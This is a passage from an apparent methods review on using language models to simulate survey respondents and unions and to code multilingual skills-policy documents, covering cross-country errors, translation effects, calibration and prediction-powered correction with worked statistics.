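| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Linear regression | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.1 |

The regressions were fitted to data from people who had received each intervention, so they can't replace an experiment that nobody has run. But they show that smaller errors than the models' were possible.

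Part of the error on tree planting comes from the human experiment. With 62 countries and 12 groups, there were only about 80 people per group in each country. If individual results have a standard deviation of about 40 points, the measured effect in one country has a standard error of 40 × √(2/80), or 6.3 points. Even a perfect model would then appear wrong by about 5 points on average.

Chance explains much less of the error on attitudes. Li and Ji's figures for each kind of intervention imply that GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effects by an average of about 7 points for belief and 5 for policy support. Random errors would mostly cancel in these averages, so the model systematically overestimated how much the interventions would persuade people. It overestimated most for interventions that asked people to imagine something or evoked strong emotions, such as the letter from the future, and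 least for those that appealed to what other people do or to shared values. Li and Ji suggest that the text of an argument contains the whole argument, whereas the effect of a writing exercise depends on what happens in the person's mind.

The models also overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at only 0.11. For GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt had the model infer the person's values and norms first. Li and Ji argue that this happens because people usually write about actions together with the reasons for them, and seldom about agreeing with something and then doing nothing. Simulations of labour policy could easily have the same problem. An employer who praises apprenticeships in a survey may still not hire an apprentice,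 and a simulation that misses this would make a publicity campaign look like a cheap substitute for a subsidy.

Matching people's answers more closely didn't reliably improve estimates of the experimental effects. When Li and Ji added the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation between countries rose from 0.39 to 0.65. But with the same kind of prompt, Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating the effects on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. In a second experiment, covering 12 countries, the prompt that matched individuals' answers worst gave the most accurate estimates of the effects.

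A model that simulates a country's attitudes well therefore doesn't necessarily predict an intervention's effects there accurately. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini matched individuals best, only Chile, China and Portugal were also among the ten where its predicted effects were most accurate. Two random selections of ten countries would typically have one or two in common.

### More encouraging results from American experiments

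A larger model did much better in the United States. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 answered as representative Americans under each condition, and the study compared the effects in its answers with the real ones. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. According to the economist Bickley, who was not involved in the study, GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

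A simulation like this can help a ministry choose between two letters but mislead it about whether to send either. Suppose a letter is worth sending only if it raises support by at least 3 points. If the simulation predicts a rise of 4 points and the real effect is 2, the ministry would send a letter it shouldn't.

The American results don't refute Li and Ji's. The American experiments used GPT-4, which is more capable than the three small models, and they all used text or similar survey material in one country that models' training data covers well. Nobody seems to have tested a current frontier model on the same interventions in dozens of countries. The Gulf surveys that Strategy& summarises did include interventions, using an earlier GPT model, and found that the effects differed between real and simulated participants even though their attitudes were similar.

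### Unions, employers and other organisations

The same role name can refer to organisations with very different powers in different countries, which makes organisations difficult to simulate even before accuracy is considered. Meng's simulated interviews included representatives of companies and schools, but all of them were in China and so shared the same institutions.

In Germany, a firm has to belong to its local chamber, which registers apprenticeship contracts and organises the final examinations. Employers and unions negotiate the content of each *Beruf* and also send examiners. Within a firm, employees elect a works council, which has a say in how training takes place.

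An English chamber of commerce is a voluntary association that may help plan local courses but doesn't examine apprentices. Groups of employers have drafted apprenticeship standards, which a government body then approves, and unions have no general right to share in the decision. A union that an employer recognises can appoint learning representatives, who get time off to advise colleagues about training.

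Most Japanese unions organise the employees of a single company and bargain with it. National federations of unions and employers sit on councils that advise the labour ministry. In large firms, the personnel department decides much of what new employees learn.

Asking a simulated union whether it would accept a new curriculum for bricklayers means something different in Germany, England and Japan. The German union takes part in the negotiation and can refuse to agree. The English one can campaign, and the Japanese company union may never have had to take a position. If the model's German union sounds more demanding than its Japanese one, their different powers may entirely explain the difference. A comparison makes more sense if researchers choose the actors by their powers, for example whoever can block a change to the curriculum, and state those powers in the prompt.

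There seems to be no published test of whether a model playing a named union or employers' association takes the position that the organisation actually took. The nearest work covers other actors, so it provides little evidence about how, for example, a metalworkers' union would respond to a training levy. *What Would an LLM Do?* compared models' choices with those of homelessness specialists, researchers have begun to compare simulated parliamentary debates with real ones, and Das and colleagues cite a simulation of diplomatic positions.

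Another problem with simulated negotiations is that models tend to agree with each other. Das and colleagues paired personas who had rated a policy low on all three questions with personas who had rated it high, and had them discuss it. In 91.6% of the conversations, the second speaker began by explicitly agreeing with the first. The instructions probably contributed, since they told each speaker to address the other's latest point and add something new. Still, a ministry that rehearsed with such personas could find the real talks much harder than it expected.

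Researchers can test these simulations properly because governments regularly consult unions and employers on draft laws, and many of the responses are public. They could give a model the draft, the name of the organisation and its country, then compare the simulated response with the real one on support or opposition, the conditions attached and the changes requested. The consultation would have to be more recent than the model's training data.

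The number of proposals would limit how much such a test could show. Running the prompt a thousand times doesn't add evidence about the real union, which took only one position on each proposal. With ten proposals and an even chance of support or opposition, a model that guesses would get at least nine right about 1% of the time, so nine correct answers would be fairly good evidence. But beating chance is too easy a standard if unions nearly always favour a levy and employers nearly always oppose it. The model would have to do better than that rule, and better than repeating what the organisation said about the last similar proposal.

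Coders should also record the powers that each simulated organisation claims. A model might correctly predict that an English chamber of commerce opposes the levy, but have it offer to revise the apprentices' final examination in return for a lower one. The model would then have wrongly given the English chamber a German chamber's role in examinations.

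## Models as readers of policy documents in several languages

An analyst can have a model read what a union or an employers' federation has published instead of simulating the organization. Models can also read skills strategies, party manifestos, parliamentary debates and job advertisements. But comparing countries usually involves several languages, and if a model reads one of them less well, the results can show a difference between countries that doesn't exist.

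### Skills and technology policy in seven countries

*Cross-country skills-technology policy debates through large language models* (Einhoff, López Trejos and Paunov, 2025), an OECD working paper, compares policy debates about skills and technology in Austria, Canada, Finland, Germany, Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Its keywords include ChatGPT and topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. The paper found that digital skills and STEM skills (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) dominated the debates, while green skills received relatively little attention. Soft skills came up in every field of technology. Common policy instruments included collaborative platforms and direct financial support.

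Einhoff and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis needs expert oversight and careful interpretation, and the result on green skills shows why. In *Innovation policy transformed?*, a companion paper on the innovation strategies of 24 OECD countries, Einhoff and Paunov (2025) found that the green transition was the most prominent goal, with 18.6% of the strategies' topics, compared with 9.5% for digitalisation. Governments may well set green goals without saying what workers need to learn. But if the analysis classes a plan to retrain electricians to install heat pumps under technical skills, the apparent neglect of green skills is partly a result of the categories. An expert could check this by reading a sample of the passages on technical skills.

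These findings mostly describe what the seven countries have in common. A claim that they differ, such as that Korea pays less attention to soft skills than Canada, would need more support. The seven governments publish in English, French, German, Finnish, Swedish and Korean, and the comparison is fair only if the model recognises soft skills equally well in each language. Using English versions of the documents doesn't fully solve this problem, because a translator has already chosen the terms.

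### How uneven accuracy creates a false difference

Suppose a model goes through the skills strategies of countries A and B and marks every paragraph about training by employers. Sensitivity is the share of relevant paragraphs that it marks. Specificity is the share of other paragraphs that it correctly leaves unmarked. If the true share of relevant paragraphs is p, the model reports a share of

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

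The first term counts the relevant paragraphs it finds, and the second counts its false alarms. Let p be 0.40 in both countries and specificity 0.95 in both languages, but let sensitivity be 0.90 in A's language and 0.70 in B's:

A: 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.39

B: 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.31

The analyst would report that employers' training takes up 39% of A's strategy and 31% of B's, although the true share is 40% in both. Longer documents would make this false gap look more certain. The same errors can also hide a real difference. If the true share were still 40% in A but 52% in B, the analyst would report 39% for both.

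Rearranging the formula gives

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

which has the form of the equation for a survey answer, x = τ + λη + ε, without the random error. The rate of false alarms is the origin τ. The unit λ is 0.85 in A's language and 0.65 in B's, so the two reported shares are on different scales. Even if λ were 0.85 in both languages, a real gap of 20 points would shrink to 17.

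This problem is hard to detect from overall accuracy. In the example, the model classifies 93% of paragraphs correctly in A and 85% in B, which both look respectable. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in an innovation policy survey for several countries from public web sources. On structured items, such as a policy's target groups, the models' answers agreed with those of human respondents 84% to 95% of the time. That is a good result, but if agreement varies by country, the range is wide enough to allow a false gap like the one in the example.

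False alarms matter more for rare topics. If the true share is 5% and sensitivity is 0.90 in both languages, a specificity of 0.95 in one language gives a reported share of about 9%, while 0.90 in the other gives 14%. Both figures are far too high, and the gap between them is about as large as the true share. Einhoff and Paunov's results include similarly small shares, such as 5.2% for policy agility and 2.3% for directional policy, and at that level small differences between countries are hard to interpret.

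Sensitivity can be far below 0.70, even for a current model reading English. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, had GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, sort 322 BBC news articles into those about conflict and the rest, using an earlier study's prompt without a codebook. It identified 5 of the 53 articles about conflict and wrongly marked 14 others as conflict, so its sensitivity was 9% and its specificity 95%. It classified 81% of the articles correctly but would have put the share of conflict articles at 6%, when the true share was 16%.

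### Accuracy by language and by parliament

One of the largest projects of this kind covers 8 million speeches from 28 European national and regional parliaments. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, assigned each speech to one of 21 policy topics, such as health or immigration, or to "other". They first had GPT-4o label a sample of 1,200 speeches from each parliament, for about $100 in total. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels and used it to classify the full collection.

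They checked both models against a human coder in four languages. The table gives F1 scores averaged over all topics. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of marked texts that belong to the topic, and a perfect score is 1.

| | English | Serbian | Croatian | Bosnian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Smaller model | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute the low Bosnian score in the table to the debates themselves, which are less structured and contain more borderline cases. Knowledge of the language can hardly explain the difference of 0.09 between Serbian and Bosnian, since speakers of Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian understand one another without difficulty. The table therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of how well the models know each language. A model might do just as badly on a perfect English translation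 of the Bosnian debates. The errors harm a comparison of countries whatever their cause, but using a model with better Bosnian wouldn't do much to reduce them.

Some of the remaining error is ordinary disagreement about a speech's topic. When three people coded about 400 Croatian speeches, their agreement with one another was between 0.59 and 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's agreement with them was between 0.60 and 0.64.

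These scores can't go straight into the formula, because an F1 score doesn't give sensitivity and specificity separately and the test speeches were not a random sample. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues drew 40 speeches for each topic, using the topics GPT-4o had assigned, which gives rare topics far more weight than they have in parliament. The project compares 28 parliaments, but 24 of them had no human test. In the final results, Bosnia has by far the largest share of speeches on government operations. That may be real, but the models were also less accurate on Bosnia's parliament than on the other three tested.

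*Introducing HALC* (2025) compared model and human coding of party manifestos from Spain, Germany and the United States. The models agreed substantially with people on the Spanish and German texts but less on the American ones, so English was not the easiest language in this study. Instructions in English worked about equally well for all three. The prompt language may therefore matter less when a model reads a text than when it plays a person, though one coding task is limited evidence.

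The best result for a current model comes from Denney and DiGiuseppe, who also had GPT-6 Luna rate 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on subsidies for coal mines. The model read 429 sentences in their original languages and scored how far each supported or opposed the subsidies. Its averages for the speeches correlated at 0.947 with those of crowd workers, who had coded the debate in six languages. GPT-4o had reached 0.93. Both correlations are high, but they aren't broken down by language, and 36 speeches would leave only a handful in most languages. A model could rate every Polish speech as slightly too supportive of the subsidies and still get a correlation this high.

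The data for a better test already exist. The Manifesto Project collects party manifestos from many countries, and trained country experts code them sentence by sentence, according to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). Denney and DiGiuseppe had current models screen 121,877 of these sentences for mentions of the European Union. Splitting the results by language would give the models' sensitivity and specificity in each language.

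### Translation before coding

Many researchers first translate all the documents into English so that the model reads only one language. This makes it matter less that the model handles some languages better than others, but the translations can vary in quality.

In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) tested this with comments on a Luxembourg news site. Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers, so models have seen little of it. Two experts sorted sentences about language into five categories, such as worrying that Luxembourgish is dying out or blaming someone for its situation. Four models then did the same with the original comments and with machine translations that the researchers had partly corrected. The table gives F1 scores weighted by the size of each category.

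| | Luxembourgish | German | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.558 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.596 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.537 | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.514 |
| Magistral Small | 0.436 | 0.450 | 0.461 | 0.462 |

Translation into English helped GPT-5 a little and hurt DeepSeek-V3 by about as much. Better translations didn't increase GPT-5's gain, which was 0.003 on sentences whose translations people had corrected thoroughly and 0.032 on the others. Milano and colleagues recommend keeping the original text. But Luxembourgish is a favourable case for this, because it shares much of its grammar and vocabulary with German and French, which models handle well. Translation might help more with a small language that has no such relatives.

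Translation can also lose some of what the comments express. Some writers use capital letters for emphasis, and Milano and colleagues did not correct the spelling because correct or incorrect spelling can express an attitude to Luxembourgish. In labour policy, translation can lose the distinction between *déclassement* and *inadéquation des compétences*, since both can become "skills mismatch" in English.

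Translation quality can also depend on the speaker's party. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) scored Llama 3.1 70B's translations of European Parliament speeches by their overlap with reference translations. Translations into English scored 41.6 for the Socialists and Democrats and 39.8 for the left-wing NGL group, and scores differed significantly by party in every target language. It isn't clear whether these differences in wording are large enough to change how a coder would classify a speech. If they are, a country with many members in a lower-scoring group would get worse translations for reasons unrelated to its language.

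In the Luxembourg test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language. Averaged over the four languages, GPT-5 found 61% of the sentences about the status of languages, and DeepSeek-V3 found 22%. Given the models' precision, these rates imply that GPT-5 marked roughly 160 sentences as being on this topic and DeepSeek-V3 roughly 55, compared with the 125 the experts counted. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a model means choosing a particular pattern of errors, and that results become biased when this pattern is related to a variable in the study. A cross-national comparison would be biased in this way if the model's errors varied by country.

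### Categories from one country

Even a model that read every language perfectly could report a false difference between countries if the coding scheme came from one country. For example, a scheme for studying bricklayers' training that was based on English occupational standards would have categories for laying bricks and setting out a wall, but perhaps none for the employment law that German apprentices also learn. The model would have to code those passages as "other", and German training would appear to contain less occupational content than it does.

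Lists of skills and occupations can divide the same work in different ways. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the American database O\*NET follows the US classification of occupations, while the European list, ESCO, follows an international one. To compare job advertisements coded with different lists, researchers need a mapping table that pairs each entry in one list with an entry in the other. This works badly when one list has a single entry for "site supervision" and the other splits that work into safety, scheduling and quality control.

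An older case from the border between the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, shows that a shared language doesn't remove the problem. In *DataOps for Societal Intelligence*, Tamburri, Van Den Heuvel and Garriga (2021) wanted to help people find work across the border. Belgium had its own list of skills, Competent, and the Netherlands had recently received a separate version. Tamburri and colleagues also cite a 2016 European Commission pilot in which mapping tables transferred 81% to 92% of skills incorrectly. Mapping 610 skills by hand took about 60 hours. Tamburri and colleagues don't say which lists the pilot mapped, so its error rate doesn't measure how much Dutch and Flemish categories differ.

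Tamburri and colleagues hoped to do better with multilingual BERT. They trained it to pick out the sentences in Dutch job vacancies that mention a skill, and it was correct about 82% of the time. They left matching those skills to a common list for later work. They also warned that a model trained on vacancies from the Netherlands might not work as well on Flemish ones.

Newer systems match advertisements to a list by meaning, without a mapping table. *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (2026) used a language model to write training examples from ESCO's definitions. A smaller model trained on these examples then assigned European skill categories to real Chinese job advertisements. It reached an F1 score of 0.72 when allowed five skills per text, which is impressive for a system that had seen no labelled advertisements. But the score measures only how well the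 system finds the right European category. If Chinese employers ask for something that ESCO doesn't list, the system can only assign the nearest European skill, and a comparison based on its output would make the Chinese and European labour markets look more alike than they are.

The wording of the categories matters even within one language. When Denney and DiGiuseppe gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B only the names of types of terrorist attack, it identified 28% of the assassinations. With the definitions from the coders' handbook, it identified 75%, but the share of bombings it identified fell from 85% to 73%. Some incidents were both assassinations and bombings, and the handbook explains which label takes priority. National coding traditions contain many such conventions, and a model that hasn't learned them will miscount even if it interprets every sentence correctly.

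Cole and colleagues had a second model check whether the first model's answers were relevant and supported by evidence. This should catch an invented subsidy, but it is less likely to catch a category that doesn't fit the country, such as "trade union" for a German works council. *JuICE* (2026), which tested models as judges of cultural errors, found that they were better at detecting surface errors and errors in checkable facts than errors that take local knowledge to recognise.

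### Telling the three sources of error apart

Weak reading, translation and unsuitable categories can all produce the same false gap, but researchers can separate them by varying one thing at a time. To test reading, they could give the model official versions of one text in several languages. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* uses a suitable dataset, which has the same European Parliament speeches in 21 languages. If the model finds employers' training in 39% of the English passages and 31% of the Finnish ones, differences between the countries can't explain the gap, because the content is the same. To test translation, they could machine-translate the Finnish version into English and compare the model's codes for that translation with its codes for the official English version.

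Testing the categories requires people who know each country. Native speakers would code documents from their own country with the common scheme and write down their own category whenever none fits. If Germans do this for 20% of passages and Britons for 3%, the scheme fits German documents less well than British ones, and a better model won't fix that.

Human coding is also the only way to learn a model's sensitivity in each language. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) notes that researchers turn to models in the first place because good human coding is hard to get in many languages. But detecting a serious problem doesn't take much of it. With 100 relevant paragraphs per language, the estimated difference between sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.055, so a gap of 0.20 would be hard to miss.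 To find those 100 paragraphs, coders would need to read about 250 in each language if 40% are relevant, or about 2,000 for a topic that takes up 5% of the text.

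## Methods of correction and what each restores

When a simulation is wrong about a country, researchers can describe the respondents better, retrain the model, or survey some real people and adjust the result. These methods correct different errors, as the table shows. "Spread" here means disagreement within a country.

| Method | Order of countries | Level | Spread | Individual-level accuracy | Meaning |
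|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas built from values, with calibration | Not reported | Better | Better | Not shown | No |
| Fitting to national scores | Only as good as the scores | No | No | No | No |
| Training on survey results | Slightly better | Better | Depends on the training | Not shown | No |
| Long interviews | Untested | Better | Better | Better on familiar topics | Untested |
| Correction with real answers | Yes, with a sample in every country | Yes | Yes, answer by answer | No | No |

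### Personas built from people's values

Most personas describe a person's age, schooling and work, which predict attitudes only weakly. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) describe what the person values instead. They started from World Values Survey respondents in the United Kingdom and nine places at the edges of the cultural map, including Moldova, Japan, Ghana and Jordan. A language model turned each respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the map into sentences beginning with "You", one per answer. Each sentence had to suggest that answer and as little else as possible, so that a persona who disapproves of homosexuality wouldn't become conservative about everything. Sentences written without this precaution gave worse results.

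Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 then answered 35 other questions from the survey as these personas. For most combinations of model and country, the average answers were closer to the real averages than when the models used a country label or a demographic persona. The gains were largest in places where models usually match people's answers poorly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality helped only a little. In Wang's experiment, the country's name accounted for nearly all of the effect, but those personas included almost nothing about values.

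The test was fairly easy, because the ten questions behind the map include how important God is in the respondent's life, and the test questions include how important religion is. Views on a training levy are much further from anything in the persona. The method also needs a survey of values in every country, and information about a value can help in one country but mislead in another. Adding whether people put self-expression above economic security improved the results for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. Abels and colleagues report the size of the errors in each country, but not whether the simulated answers put the countries in the right order.

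The simulated answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a calibration step. Raising the temperature spreads a model's answers out, but it also moves the average. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 60% and 20%. The average is 3.94 and the standard deviation 0.77. Doubling the temperature raises the standard deviation to 1.10, but the average falls to 3.66. The calibration therefore combines the temperature T with a second adjustment β that pushes the average back:

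q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · e^(βk)

Here p_k is the original probability of answer k and q_k is the new one. In the example, with T = 2 and the β that restores the average of 3.94, the standard deviation is 0.99. Abels and colleagues chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the spread came much closer to that of real respondents.

This calibration doesn't correct any error in the average. It also adds no information about who disagrees with whom, so an analyst could use the calibrated answers to judge how divided a country is, but not to identify who opposes a reform.

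### Fitting a model to national scores

Surveying values in every country is expensive, so Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, tried using only six published numbers per country. These came from the Global Preferences Survey, which scores countries on trust, risk taking, patience, altruism, willingness to return favours and willingness to punish unfairness. They used only the sign of each score. They then took 658 invented scenarios, each with two responses that expressed more or less of one trait. For trust, for example, they marked the more trusting response as preferred if the country's score was positive, and the less trusting one if it was negative. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 16 countries, using preference optimisation on 526 of these pairs.

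They tested the versions on questions from the World Values Survey without naming a country in the prompt. On trust, the models' ranking of the countries correlated at 0.74 with the original trust scores. Seven of the countries had positive scores and nine had negative ones, and the models ranked all seven above all nine. That separation alone would produce an average rank correlation of 0.74, even if the order within each group were random.

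The correlation with people's actual answers to the same trust questions was 0.32 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.77). The human answers correlated at only 0.39 with the trust scores, so part of the problem may be that the two surveys measure different kinds of trust. The tuned models' answer distributions matched real ones less well than the untuned model's did when it was just given the country's name. India and Greece have the same six signs, so their models had identical training data, and any difference between them came from randomness in training.

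Fitting a model to national scores makes the assumptions visible. A researcher can see that the simulated Germans are distrustful because their trust score was negative. But the output contains roughly the same information as the scores, so a researcher comparing countries could use the published scores directly.

### Training on survey results

Researchers who have full survey results for many countries can train on those instead. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. The prompt asked how someone from a given country would answer. The training then compared the probability the model gave to each answer with that answer's share among real respondents:

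loss = Σ P_human · log(P_human / P_model)

The loss is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In Ziaei's tests, training on one respondent's answer at a time reduced the spread.

Cao and colleagues held back eight African countries and a block of questions from training. The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with another chosen at random.

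| | Before training | After training, wrong country | After training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| New countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

Training helped a lot everywhere, including on a separate survey by the Pew Research Center, and it worked almost as well in Chinese. New questions were harder for the model than new countries. But between 76% and 89% of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had mostly learned how people anywhere tend to answer such questions, which brings its distributions closer to every country's but reveals little about how countries differ. Cao and colleagues also found that the simulated countries were too similar both before and after training. For comparing countries, the improvement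 from the middle column to the right-hand one matters most, and it was at most 0.055.

A newer European system starts from the national result and predicts only how groups within the country differ from it. For *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Imam trained an open model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. For example, the model might predict young women's answers from those of the whole country. On opinion surveys of a kind it had seen in training, it got the direction of 84% of the group differences right. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which also received the national result, got 83% and 81%, and a simple statistical model of each group's usual difference from the national result got 77%.

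The general models did better on new questions. About 4.7% of the answers Imam's model predicted would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5. On later rounds of surveys that mostly repeated old questions, it was more accurate to assume that each group's last known difference from the national figure still held. Imam, who founded the company that sells the system, has not released its training data, so others can't check whether the test questions were new.

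A correction that relies on measured national figures might help a ministry whose national poll includes too few young workers. It does not help compare countries, because someone has to measure each country's figures first.

### Agents built from long interviews

Unlike these methods, interview-based simulation aims at individual-level accuracy, because interviews contain what distinguishes one 47-year-old factory worker from another. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys. The current version of the study gives Claude Opus 5.5 a person's transcript, survey answers or both, and asks it to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as that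 person. The researchers removed test questions that overlapped with the interview or with other survey questions.

| Information given to the model | Answers that matched the participant's |
|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

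The combined material also raised the spread ratio from 0.70 to 0.87 and roughly halved the error in the averages, from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. It did not help predict what people did with real money in economic games. In five experiments, the simulated effects were still typically about five times too large, down from eight times.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results from agents built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, simulated and real answers had an average correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the agents had only demographic facts. Adding the 500 answers did not significantly improve how close each simulated answer was, on average, to the real one.

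The two studies used different measures and models, but the choice of questions probably explains much of their disagreement. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of their test questions and evidence for inferring it for about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues tested material that the personas did not cover directly. Questions about a new levy or a new kind of certificate are more like Peng's than Park's, unless the interviewer asks about training.

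Both studies took place in the United States and in English. Participants in Park's study received $60 each, so a thousand interviews in each of 30 countries would cost $1.8 million in payments alone. Someone who gives a two-hour interview could also answer the levy question directly. The expense makes sense only if researchers plan to put many later questions to the simulated panel.

Even these agents are of little use for estimating a national average. Peng and colleagues calculate that the error in their agents' averages was about as large as the error from averaging the answers of ten randomly chosen people.

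### Correcting the average with real answers

Researchers can measure how wrong the model is instead of trying to fix it. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested a correction called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a ministry wants to know workers' average support for a levy, on a scale from 0 to 10.

1. The model answers as each person on a long list that represents the country's workers. The average is 6.5.
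2. Researchers draw a random sample of real workers and ask them. Their average is 5.1.
3. The model answers as those same workers, with the same prompt. Its average is 6.3.
4. The gap between the real and simulated answers is 5.1 − 6.3 = −1.2. Adding it to 6.5 gives 5.3.

With f for a simulated answer, y for a real one, N personas on the long list and n people in the sample, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f) = 6.5 + (−1.2) = 5.3

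The model's bias is in both averages of f, so it cancels. This works however bad the model is, as long as the sample is random and nobody changes the prompt between steps 1 and 3. If opponents of the levy are more likely to answer the survey, the corrected estimate will be too low, just as the survey's own average would be.

The result is 0.2 higher than the real workers' average of 5.1. The model expected slightly less support from the workers in the sample (6.3) than from workers in general (6.5), and the correction takes this as a sign that the sample contains a few too many opponents. That is sensible only if the model can tell supporters from opponents. A weight w lets the researcher decide how far to trust it:

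5.1 + w · (6.5 − 6.3)

With w = 1 this gives 5.3, and with w = 0, which leaves out the model, it gives 5.1. Applying the same procedure to the share of people who choose each answer also corrects the spread. The procedure doesn't change any individual simulated answer.

Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction using 100 real answers on three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used GPT-4o mini and three small open models. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how they prompted or trained the models. With the correction and a weight chosen from the data, the error was 3% to 5%.

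The improvement came mostly from the 100 people's answers. A random sample is unbiased without any model, and the chosen weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected figure was mostly the human average. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with 74 people from a South Korean survey on COVID-19 misinformation. Four ways of prompting a model put average belief in false claims between 1.77 and 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 4. After correction, all four gave 2.11 or 2.12, while the whole survey's average was 2.04. The correction improved the worst simulation but made some of the better ones slightly worse, because it pulled them all towards the 74 people's answers.

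Choi and colleagues also warn against training a model on the same people whose answers are later used for the correction. The model may have memorised those answers, in which case the gap in step 4 is close to zero and the bias for everyone else stays in the estimate. Krsteski and colleagues kept the two groups separate. With 1,000 real answers to divide, bias was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

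Each country needs its own correction. Wang's simulated averages were 0.36 points too high in Finland and 1.40 too high in Bulgaria. Subtracting the midpoint of these errors, 0.88, from both averages would leave Finland 0.52 too low and Bulgaria 0.52 too high, and the gap between them would be as wrong as before. A shared correction can also make estimates worse for some groups within a country. In the diet survey, a correction for the whole population reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

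### How many real answers a simulation saves

If the correction relies mainly on real answers, the simulation is worth running only when it reduces the number of people one has to ask. The variance of the corrected estimate is

w² · Var(f)/N + Var(y − w·f)/n

Simulated cases are cheap, so let N grow without limit. The first term disappears. Write r for individual-level accuracy and s for the within-country spread ratio. The second term becomes

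(Var(y)/n) · (1 − 2wrs + w²s²)

It is smallest at w = r/s, where it equals

(Var(y)/n) · (1 − r²)

Without a model, the estimate from a survey of n people has a variance of Var(y)/n. Adding a model can lower this only to (1 − r²)Var(y)/n, even with unlimited simulated cases and the best possible weight.

| Individual-level accuracy r | Reduction in variance | What 1,000 real answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
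| 0.03 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 0.21 | 4.4% | 1,046 |
| 0.55 | 30% | 1,430 |
| 0.77 | 60% | 2,500 |

The first row is roughly the best median that language models reached in Wang's main tests. The second row comes from Wang's regression on five facts about each person, which uses no language model. Peng's agents, with their 500 answers, come close to that value. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) illustrates the method with the accuracies in the last two rows, which are well above any in the cross-national tests.

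The weight matters a great deal when r is low. Giving the model full weight (w = 1) helps only if s is less than 2r. For one of Wang's models, the spread within countries was about 0.6 of the human spread (s = 0.6). With r = 0.03, full weight would multiply the variance by about 1.32 (1 − 0.036 + 0.36), so the researcher would do better to leave out the simulated answers. Krsteski and colleagues found that full weight was equivalent to losing 32% to 43% of their real respondents on average, while the best weights were equivalent to gaining 1% to 7%.

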